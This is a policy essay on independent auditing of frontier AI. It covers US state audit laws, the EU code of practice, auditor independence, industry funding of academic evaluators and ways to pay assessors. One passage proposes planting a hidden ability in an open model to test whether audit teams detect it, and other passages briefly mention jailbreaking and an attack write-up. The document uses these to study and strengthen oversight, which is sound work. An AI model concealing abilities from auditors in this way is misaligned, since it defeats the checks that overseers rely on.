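Suppose a developer has promised that a second team will review its tests for biological weapons risk before each release. A researcher could pick the most interesting release, study it for a year and conclude that the evidence is mixed. An auditor has to check every release in the period, finish by a set date and sign a conclusion on whether the developer kept its promise, even if she finds a more interesting question along the way.

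Investors, insurers and regulators may act on an auditor's conclusion without seeing the evidence. People who lose money because an auditor was careless may be able to sue her firm, whereas an academic who makes an honest mistake normally just publishes a correction. Audit firms therefore buy insurance, keep detailed records and have a second person review the audit file. University laboratories could do the same, but few have had a reason to.

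An audit's reliability also depends on what the auditor saw. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance. At the first, which the paper equates with the best current practice, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. The second requires more confidential information and covers the whole company. At the fourth, the auditor could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to do audits at the top two levels. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that assess AI and would gain from more demand for audits. The levels are still useful because a reader who sees only the word "audit" may assume it means the fourth level.

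### The duty in Illinois

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. California and New York already imposed safety and reporting duties on large developers, but Illinois was the first state to also require a yearly independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies its audit requirement to developers that have used more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train a model and whose corporate group had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The auditor checks compliance with one section of the act, which requires the developer to publish a safety framework and follow it, report on each new model, send Illinois summaries of the risks from internal use, and not mislead anyone about catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten subjects,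 such as how the developer sets danger thresholds, but the developer decides where to set them. A company that followed a weak framework could therefore pass, so passing the audit doesn't show that its models are safe.

The developer must give the auditor all the material reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The auditor's report must describe any important failures to comply, assess the company's internal controls, explain the audit methods and disclose conflicts of interest. The developer then has 30 days to publish the report with redactions, and must describe and justify each redaction as far as secrecy allows. Officials are also entitled only to the redacted version, although another clause allows for the possibility that they may hold a full copy.

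Nobody licenses auditors under the act. The developer chooses and pays its own auditor, but the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience of employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety, and must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", which barely exist for AI. The act doesn't define "third party", so it doesn't exclude universities. The audit clause also doesn't use the word "person", which the act limits to nongovernmental bodies and which might have excluded state universities.

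A university's lawyers would worry about the restrictions on the auditor and about liability. The developer may ban note-taking, require the auditor to work on its premises and impose confidentiality, and the act gives the auditor no right to publish anything. The act's fines, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, fall on the developer, and private citizens cannot sue under the act. But it doesn't protect the auditor from claims under other laws, and a wealthy university would be an attractive target for them.

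### Approval and registration in California and Connecticut

California passed two laws in September 2026 that regulate auditors but do not require any developer to hire one. The first, SB 813, lets the state's Government Operations Agency designate independent verification organisations, which are auditors that have shown expertise in assessing AI risks. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) lists an "academic institution" among the bodies that can be AI auditors, so a university can apply.

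The agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the application rules and criteria. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) gives 2028 as the deadline for organisations to be designated, but the law contains no such deadline. The agency must consider whether applicants have enough technical staff, manage conflicts of interest and are free from the control of the companies they assess. Designated organisations may charge market rates, and must report every year on their methods and on changes in their funding that bear on their independence.

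Developers have little legal incentive to use an auditor. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) summarises an early draft of the bill, which would have had courts presume that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. Legislators dropped this presumption, and under the final version an audit is relevant evidence in a lawsuit but doesn't settle it. Dropping the presumption seems wise while audit methods are immature, because developers with something to hide would gain the most from a certificate that protects them from claims.

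The second law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors. From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). SB 813 uses the same term for audits of the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. If AB 1405 means the same thing, a university that checks a developer's compliance will have to register, but a professor who tests a public chatbot will not. Anyone may report a registered auditor for misconduct, and the agency can remove that auditor from the register.

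Kalkar and colleagues report that Connecticut's omnibus law of May 2026 creates a small trial in which the state can select up to five verification organisations to assess AI systems against state standards. Companies take part voluntarily, and those that pass can get some evidentiary support in civil cases. Virginia has only commissioned a study of the idea. An Ohio bill for voluntary licences, introduced in December 2025, had not passed by October 2026.

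| Measure | Status | Must developers have an audit? | Who approves the auditor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Law, with audits from 2028 | Yes, every year | Nobody |
| California SB 813 | Law, with criteria due by 2028 | No | Government Operations Agency |
| California AB 1405 | Law, with a register by 2029 | No | Auditors register with the same agency |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Law, as a pilot | No | Department of Consumer Protection |
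| Great American Artificial Intelligence Act | Federal discussion draft | Yes, twice a year | CAISI |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Federal bill | Yes, twice a year | Department of Commerce |

The two federal measures are only proposals. The first is a June 2026 draft that its sponsors circulated for comment. It would override some state laws and protect licensed auditors from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct. That protection would remove much of a university's worry about liability, but also some of the pressure to be careful. The draft relies on CAISI, which the administration has since renamed and redirected. Members of both parties introduced the second measure in July, and it was still pending in October. It will lapse unless it passes before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

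Illinois may accept compliance with a federal law in place of its own if the federal law requires equally strict independent audits of risk assessments and incident reporting.

### Outside evaluators under the EU code

Developers can sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter covers models that pose systemic risk. The chapter deals with testing models, which is more familiar work for universities, so a university could take part without giving an opinion on a whole company.

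A developer that signs the chapter agrees to have independent outsiders evaluate its model for systemic risks, in addition to its own tests. It doesn't need outside evaluators if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. It may also go ahead without them if it searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. In that case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

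To qualify, evaluators need expertise in the risk, experience testing models, good information security and a willingness to protect commercial secrets. They must not depend on the developer financially or let it control their conclusions. A well-run university laboratory could meet these conditions if it did not depend on the developer's grants.

Under the code, the developer also gives an "adequate" number of independent evaluators free access to a model once it is on the market. They get the model's most capable version, the version with the fewest safeguards, and the model's written reasoning if available. This is much more access than a customer gets. The developer selects the evaluators by criteria it must publish, and it may not train its models on their tests without permission.

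It also promises not to retaliate against these evaluators, legally or technically, for testing the model or publishing what they find. In return, they must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse people's data, endanger the public or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the developer's disclosure procedure, which can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days. A doctoral student with this status would be far safer than one who jailbreaks a chatbot from an ordinary account, but the developer has to accept her as an evaluator first. Because "adequate" is vague, a reluctant company can accept very few evaluators. Meta refused to sign the code when it came out.

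### Would a university centre count as independent?

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose all financial ties and to observe a waiting period when they move to or from a developer. They also want standard terms of engagement, so that companies cannot shop around for a lenient auditor. Kalkar and colleagues endorse the AI Evaluator Forum's rule that nobody may assess a company in which they or their immediate family directly own shares. The international ethics code for accountants is a useful guide to limiting dependence on one client. It requires safeguards once a listed company provides more than 15 per cent of its auditor's fees for two years in a row, and the auditor generally has to leave if this continues for five years.

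A hypothetical AI centre at a private university in Illinois has 12 staff and receives $3 million a year in public and charitable grants. A publicly traded developer also gives it $500,000 a year and offers another $600,000 for the annual audit. The centre's deputy director owns $20,000 of the developer's shares. The university has an income of $2 billion, and its endowment directly owns $8 million of the same shares.

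| | Counting only the centre | Counting the whole university |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's share of income, with gift and fee | 27% | 0.06% |
| Developer's share of income, with fee alone | 17% | 0.03% |
| Shares in the developer | $20,000 | At least $8.02 million |

A university that could choose which unit to count for each test could count the whole university for income, and pass easily, but only the centre for investments, which would leave out the endowment. It would then have only the deputy director's shares to deal with.

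Income should be measured at the level of the centre, because several of its 12 staff might lose their jobs if the developer leaves, while nobody in the history department will. Gifts should count as well as fees, because losing a gift would hurt the centre just as much. If the centre gave up the gift, the audit would still provide 17 per cent of its income, and it would need another $400,000 a year from elsewhere to bring that down to 15 per cent.

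The university's own shareholdings have to count too. The centre is not a separate legal body, so the university would sign the audit contract and would presumably be the "third party" under the Illinois act. The act bars an audit if either side has a "financial interest" in the other, with no exception for small holdings. On a plain reading, the university cannot be the auditor until its endowment sells its $8 million in shares. A very strict reading would also stop almost any university with a diversified endowment from auditing Google, because its index funds probably hold shares in Google's parent company. Counting only direct holdings, as the AI Evaluator Forum does for individuals, would be more sensible.

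The deputy director can sell her shares or stay out of the audit. If she stays out, she would also have to give up any say over the auditors' pay and promotion, which is awkward in a centre of 12 people.

The gift may not be a "financial interest" in Illinois, because it gives the developer no stake in the university. California's AB 1405 is broader and forbids an audit where any financial, business or other relationship would reasonably be expected to impair the auditor's independence. A yearly gift almost as large as the audit fee probably meets that test. AB 1405 also bars an auditor from seeking or accepting work with the client during the audit, but she could join the developer as soon as the audit is over. An earlier draft required a 12-month gap between auditing a developer and working for it, in either order.

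The university could turn the centre into a separate non-profit to keep the endowment out of the calculation. The new body would still have the income problem, and its staff might lose the secure posts that made a university attractive. Joining a consortium looks more practical. Brundage and colleagues would let several organisations share an audit, as would Kalkar and colleagues, who want one lead organisation to remain accountable. An audit firm could sign the report and carry the insurance while the university supplied virologists or statisticians. Anyone who worked on the audit would still have to meet the independence rules.

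### Designing methods, training auditors and checking their work

Universities may do more good by helping make others' audits reliable. An auditor can apply a test perfectly and still reach the wrong conclusion because the test doesn't measure what she thinks it does. Kalkar and colleagues therefore want separate institutions, which could include academic laboratories, to check the audit methods. They point to forensic science, where reviewers have examined whether good evidence supported established techniques.

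A university laboratory could test an audit method without a developer's permission or confidential access, and it could publish the result. It could take a model with downloadable weights, train it to hide a particular ability, and give it to ten audit teams without telling them what to look for. If only three teams found the ability, a clean report from that method would be weak evidence that a model has no hidden abilities. An ability planted in a small open model may be easier to find than one that arises by itself in a frontier model, so a high detection rate would be weaker evidence of how well the method works on frontier models than a low one.

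The same exercise could serve as an exam. Kalkar and colleagues want auditors to take regular skill tests, ideally mixed in with their ordinary work so they don't know which cases are real. Kalkar and colleagues also worry that today's evaluators and developers' staff belong to the same social circles and think alike about risk. Universities could train people from medicine, education and law as well as computer science. This would especially help with everyday uses of AI, such as school tutoring programs, which the paper's writers think the new laws neglect. (Chowdhury's evaluation company, Humane Intelligence, might benefit from a wider market.) Trainees would still need practice on real audits, so universities would have to arrange placements with audit firms.

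Academics could also check finished audits. Brundage and colleagues call for funding to analyse the quality of audits and for an "auditor of auditors" with the power to withdraw accreditation. Kalkar and colleagues propose that such a body inspect randomly chosen audits, high-stakes audits and audits that attract credible complaints. Professors who receive no money from developers could sit on its review teams.

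Under the Illinois act, outside academics will get only the redacted reports. They can compare the reports across companies and ask whether the stated methods support the conclusions, but they cannot see the evidence. Even if the auditor's working papers reach the state, the act exempts them from freedom of information requests. Legislators would have to give academics confidential access for them to check an auditor's work properly.

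No single university should design an audit method, train the people who use it and also review their reports, because it would have a reputation to protect whenever the method failed. If several universities were involved, one could review the audits that relied on another's methods.

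## Dependence on developers for money, computing and staff

A university may depend on the companies it studies even if it never signs an audit contract. Developers fund academic research, give university laboratories free use of their models and computers, employ professors part-time and hire many of their students. Most of this support comes without instructions about what to find, but it can affect an assessment if the laboratory would struggle without it.

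### How support can turn into influence

A developer directly controls a study if it can change or stop the work, for example through a contract that requires its approval for publication. Even without such a contract, a researcher who hopes for another grant may self-censor by leaving out a test or softening a sentence, and the developer may never find out. Money can also change which questions researchers ask, even if they answer all of them honestly. If a company pays for ten studies on making models follow instructions and nobody pays for one on how chatbots affect lonely teenagers, the published work may be sound but lopsided.

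| Support | Can the developer control the study? | What could the researcher lose? | Likely effect on the questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted gift | Normally not | Next year's gift | Small, since the laboratory decides how to spend it |
| Grant for a named project | Yes, if the contract allows it | A follow-up grant | Large, since the developer decides what to fund |
| Model credits | Yes, if it can cancel them | The ability to finish or repeat the tests | Favours questions that prompts can answer |
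| Computing | Yes, if it can withdraw it | The same | Favours studies that fit the allowance |
| Joint appointment | Yes, over work done for the company | Salary and inside knowledge | Favours the company's research interests |
| Shares | No | Part of their value | Probably small |
| A job she hopes for | No | The job | Favours work the company would value |

For most laboratories that test models, credits from developers are probably the support that matters most from day to day. They are worth little compared with a professor's salary, but the tests stop without them. Students' hopes of a job are harder to deal with. A tenured professor who owns no shares may supervise six doctoral students who would all like to work for a developer, and she may hesitate to put their names on a study that embarrasses a possible employer.

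Self-censorship is hard to detect because researchers have little reason to admit it. METR and Redwood came close to admitting it when they acknowledged that the risk of deterring future invitations had shaped how they wrote about the Hugging Face attack. Adan and colleagues cite a 2021 essay by Meredith Whittaker, who called this problem structural capture. She argued that researchers who rely on the industry's infrastructure feel pressure to avoid findings that could lose them access, even if nobody censors them.

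### Ties to industry and evidence of bias

The best-known count of such ties is *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021) by Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla, which examined the funding of computer science professors at Stanford, MIT, Berkeley and Toronto. More than half of the AI professors whose funding the study could trace had received money from large technology companies. The figure is several years old and covers only four leading universities. It shows that many professors had a conflict of interest, but the study did not test whether those with company money reached different conclusions.

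*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch, 2025) finds that industry funds a growing number of AI papers and that other researchers cite them more and more. These papers are more insular in what they cite than papers without such funding, and they favour recent work. Company money may draw researchers towards a narrow set of fashionable topics, or companies may fund people who already work on fast-moving subjects, where the relevant papers are recent. The study measures topics and citations, and it does not show that the funded papers' findings are wrong.

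Counts like these may miss many ties. Bak-Coleman and colleagues report that most scientists know they should declare payments and shares but differ on whether to declare past funding, special access to data or collaboration with a company. They suggest that journals ask authors and reviewers about such ties several times during publication, and that journalists routinely ask scientists about industry money. This would cost almost nothing, but it would only tell readers about a conflict, not remove it.

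Medicine has much better evidence of actual bias. A 2017 Cochrane review by Lundh and colleagues combined 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 27 per cent more likely to report favourable results on effectiveness and 34 per cent more likely to reach favourable overall conclusions. If 50 out of 100 independent studies reported favourable results on effectiveness, about 64 out of 100 sponsored studies would do so.

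The sponsored studies did no worse on the usual quality checks, and were more likely to keep patients and doctors from knowing who got which treatment. The bias may therefore come from choices those checks don't cover, such as comparing a new drug with a weak dose of an old one. Companies may also sponsor trials of treatments they already expect to work, which would explain part of the difference without any misconduct. But that doesn't easily explain why sponsored studies also drew more favorable conclusions from similar results.

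An AI developer can choose a flattering comparison too, as Google did when it advertised Gemini Ultra's exam score. But nobody has done a review like Cochrane's for safety assessments of frontier models. The assessments are too few and too different to combine. An outsider can rerun a test on a released model for far less than a drug trial costs, so biased results should be easier to expose. Outsiders cannot do this for an unreleased model that only one sponsored team has seen.

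### The FrontierMath dispute

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI, a research organisation, released in November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians, many of them academics, contributed to it, and the best models at the time solved fewer than 2 per cent of the problems. On 20 December OpenAI announced its o3 model and said it had solved about 25 per cent.

Around the same time, Epoch added a note to its paper acknowledging OpenAI's support. Its contract had prevented it from disclosing this earlier, and some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known. In January 2025 Epoch explained that OpenAI had commissioned the core 300 problems, owned them and had access to the solutions. Epoch was still preparing another 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. OpenAI had promised not to train its models on the problems, but only verbally.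 Epoch said it should have been more open with the mathematicians.

The dispute concerned control of the problems as well as money. A developer that holds the questions and answers can privately check its progress on them, even if it never trains on them, and OpenAI's competitors could not. Ownership also gave OpenAI a say in who else could see the problems. Academics who would not have written questions for OpenAI had no chance to decline.

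None of this shows that OpenAI's score was false. In April 2025 Epoch tested the released version of o3 and got about 10 per cent, well below the figure from OpenAI, its funder. But this was not the model OpenAI had tested in December, the set of problems had changed, and OpenAI may have given its model more computing time. No public evidence shows that OpenAI broke its promise. The case is clear evidence of a serious, undisclosed conflict of interest, but not of a biased result. Epoch also published the lower figure, which is some evidence that it did not just report what OpenAI wanted.

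Epoch could have accepted the money and still prevented most of the trouble with three simple measures: naming the funder at launch, putting the ban on training into a written agreement and withholding some of the solutions from the start.

### Who controls what a test runs on

Epoch ran the project, but the funder owned most of the questions. Adan and colleagues built the PAAI (power, access, adequacy and independence) framework to analyse arrangements in which one party designs a test and another controls what the test needs.

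Power has two parts. Design authority means deciding what counts as harm, what to test and how to score it. Infrastructure authority means controlling the computing, data, funding and models that the test needs. Access covers the terms on which an evaluator can use those resources, including for how long. Adequacy is whether the test is rigorous enough and suits the setting where people will use the system. The test for independence has three parts: freedom, means and continuity.

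Adan and colleagues applied these questions to twelve projects from November 2022 to December 2025 that evaluated AI for African languages, users or institutions. They chose the twelve from 47 candidates they had examined in detail. Three researchers separately coded every project using public documents, then discussed their disagreements until they agreed.

| Control over design | Control over infrastructure | Projects | Independence of the African participants |
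|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders | Outsiders | International multilingual test | None |
| Outsiders | Outsiders | Georgia Tech medical study, Barcelona ultrasound study | Not assessed |
| Shared | Outsiders | Kenya's part in the international agent test | Minimal |
| African team | Outsiders | Uhura, AfroBench, IrokoBench | Partial |
| African team | Partly African | Lelapa's InkubaLM | Partial |
| African team | African team | Sunbird, SAfriSenti | High |
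| African team | None used | Critique of a medical benchmark, review of AI in universities | Of the analysis only |

Uhura shows the difficulty most clearly. Masakhane, an African research community, translated two sets of test questions into six African languages and ran them on models from OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI gave the team free credits and employed several of the co-authors. The team controlled the design and published its results, but it had only black-box access, which either company could have ended. None of the access programmes used by the twelve projects offered automatic renewal.

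SAfriSenti, by contrast, came from South African universities that used their own computers, paid for some cloud services and had no dedicated grant. They collected more than 115,000 tweets in five languages and relied on volunteers to label them. Sunbird, a Ugandan organisation that works on speech recognition, needed only about 20 hours on high-end processors, which a Hewlett Foundation grant covered. Hardware was not always the obstacle. The Barcelona team ran its whole study on one ordinary graphics card, yet the five African hospitals that supplied the scans had no part in the design or analysis.

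No team that designed a test without controlling the infrastructure achieved more than partial independence. Adan and colleagues concede that this follows partly from their definitions, because they count the ability to run and repeat a test as part of independence. Some of their coding is also debatable. They count a foundation grant as the evaluator's own because the funder can't withdraw it during the funded period, although the evaluator may have nothing once that period ends. They coded Lelapa's free Microsoft credits as partial control but AfroBench's credits from Google and OpenAI as outside control, even though the providers could withdraw both. Recoding AfroBench's credits as partial control would not change the main finding, since Lelapa's independence was only partial too.

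A more important limit for assessing frontier models is that both highly independent teams trained or adapted the models they tested, so they needed nothing from OpenAI or Anthropic. None of the twelve projects combined high independence with a test of a leading commercial model, and none documented access to a model before its release or to the internals of a closed one. A university can therefore be very independent at modest cost if it studies models it can run itself, but these projects don't show that it can do the same when studying the newest closed model.

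### Three joint tests by government institutes

The African results might simply reflect a shortage of money. To check this, Adan and colleagues examined three joint tests by an international network of government AI institutes, most of them in rich countries. The tests took place in November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025. Ten institutes took part in each of the first two tests and nine in the third, which gave 29 records of what an institute did in a test.

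The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Of the others, Australia ran tests in both 2025 exercises, and France, South Korea and the EU's AI Office did so in July. Only Canada and Kenya have no documented model runs. Both translated and annotated material, Canada in Farsi and Cantonese and Kenya in Kiswahili. Because Canada is a wealthy country, national income cannot fully explain why some institutes did not run models. Four institutes that did not lead the July exercise contributed substantially to its design, and of these only Kenya's did not run a model.

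These records are incomplete. The report on the first exercise names only its three leaders, so the roles of the other seven institutes are unknown and only 22 records are useful. Official reports may also describe the leaders' work more fully. Canada and Kenya may have chosen to concentrate on languages, in which case the division of work was sensible rather than a sign of weakness.

Adan and colleagues also point out that automatic scoring in the July exercise was least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, languages whose speakers had little say over the scoring tools. The February exercise fits this pattern less well, because its automatic scorer disagreed with human reviewers most often in Japanese, in 18.9 per cent of cases, although Japan helped to lead that exercise and ran its own tests. The better argument for giving participants more control is that they can find such errors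 and rerun the test. Kenya's staff could see that the Kiswahili scores were unreliable, but no record shows that they have the right to repeat the exercise with a better scorer.

Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant get direct access to models, lead at least one part of the test, and be free to publish separately and keep using the tools afterwards. A university that joins a government's test could ask for the same terms. Co-authorship is much less useful to a university laboratory that has to stop work when the test ends.

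### Paying assessors without letting developers choose them

Refusing all industry money would remove the most obvious conflict of interest, but somebody else would have to pay. Kalkar and colleagues start from the example of credit rating agencies that relied on the banks whose products they rated. Before the 2008 financial crisis, a bank that did not get the top grade from one agency could go to another. Risky mortgage investments received top ratings, and investors relied on those ratings. A developer that pays for its own assessment can also go to another assessor if it doesn't like the result.

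One proposed alternative is a levy that companies developing or using AI would be legally required to pay into a common fund in advance. A separately governed administrator would spend the money. Assessors would bid for each job with a plan of what to test. A committee on which companies had no vote would decide which bids were technically good enough before comparing prices. The company being assessed could object to an assessor that lacked the right skills or had a documented conflict of interest, but could not pick a friendlier one. Assessors would be paid as they completed agreed stages of the work, with no bonus for a good result or for finding more failures.

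Part of the money would go into a reserve for repeat tests, which neither the companies nor the first assessor could veto. Another part would pay for shared methods, training and new assessors. Universities might find this part the most useful, since the main contracts would be for assessments that others had specified. Academics who wanted to pursue awkward questions of their own would still need other funding.

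A levy has to be compulsory to work well. If five developers each pay $10 million a year into a voluntary fund and one leaves after a harsh report, the fund loses a fifth of its income, and its managers know that the next harsh report could cost them another $10 million. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts, has some protection from this because Meta cannot take back the $130 million it put into a trust for the board, but the board still needs Meta to top up the trust.

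Even a compulsory fee does not remove the industry's influence completely. American drug companies pay fees that help fund the review of new medicines, and Kalkar and colleagues treat this as a model. But the programme comes up for renewal every five years, and the regulator negotiates its goals, including review deadlines, with the companies that pay. AI developers could similarly press for quick, narrow assessments, even without choosing the assessors.

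Other proposals rely more on the industry's cooperation. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* would have an outside organisation manage a pooled fund, partly because competitors that pool their resources may face problems under competition law. It cites the AI Safety Fund, which the Meridian Institute initially ran independently. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a testing body that would get most of its money from the industry, according to InfoCom's *Ο Χασάμπης προτείνει παγκόσμιο φορέα ελέγχου για την τεχνητή νοημοσύνη* (2026). Companies would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, and would help to develop the tests, though the body might later write its own.

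The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, is an older and more encouraging example. The US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry fund it jointly, but separate committees, both independent of the sponsors, oversee the research and review the results. In the 1990s industry groups disputed two large studies that linked fine particles in the air to premature death. The institute commissioned a reanalysis by outside researchers, which largely confirmed the findings in 2000, so industry money evidently did not prevent a result that industry disliked. It also helps the institute's credibility that its two funders have opposing interests, whereas the developers in an AI fund might all prefer lenient assessments.

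The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a single body to accredit and fund assessors. It says that safety claims about AI rest "entirely" on tests by developers or by assessors they select. That exaggerates, given the work of government institutes and academics, but letting developers choose their assessors is a real weakness. A clearinghouse that both accredits and funds assessors would also have power over them, since an assessor who fell out with it could lose both accreditation and funding. Kalkar and colleagues reduce this danger by assigning accreditation and funding to separately governed bodies.

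The government could also pay university-run centres directly. A memo in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026) suggests that the US Department of Defense use federally funded research centres to check models against classified cybersecurity benchmarks. Two of the four it names are MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. They have secure facilities, and their contracts restrict outside work, so developers could not become their funders. The memo expects 15 to 30 evaluations a year after the first year, at a total annual cost of $20 million to $50 million, or very roughly $0.7 million to $3.3 million each. The centres would be independent of developers, but their reports to the government would be classified, so the public and other academics would learn almost nothing.

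Public computing gives researchers more of the choice. Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* argues that independent researchers could check developers' safety claims if they had enough computing and proper access, and that governments and charities could contribute. Researchers need only computers to study a model with downloadable weights, but they still need the developer's permission to study a closed model. Public programmes may also rely on the industry. The US National Science Foundation's pilot of a national AI research resource, which began in 2024, included donations from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Nvidia.

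| Arrangement | Who pays? | Who chooses the assessor? | Who can withdraw support? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's grants or credits | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Levy proposed by Kalkar and colleagues | Companies, by law | Independent committee | Legislators |
| Hassabis's testing body | Mainly industry | The body itself does the testing | Developers, while it is voluntary |
| Health Effects Institute | Government and motor industry | The institute | Either funder |
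| Proposed clearinghouse | The clearinghouse | Not the developer, if it works as intended | Whoever finances the clearinghouse |
| Federally funded centres | US Department of Defense | The department | The department or Congress |
| Public computing | Mostly taxpayers | Researchers apply with their own projects | Government and any company donors |

Supporters can withdraw under every one of these arrangements, so it matters how many sources of support an assessor has. Sarma and colleagues want governments and charities to pay for continuous testing by organisations other than the developers, and they recommend spreading the related work of checking AI forecasts across universities, civil society, governments and international partners. RAND, which published their report, is among the organisations they suggest for the testing. A single laboratory can also draw on several sources. If it has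 public computing, a foundation grant and enough money of its own to pay for an ordinary account, it can lose any one of them and still finish at least part of the study.
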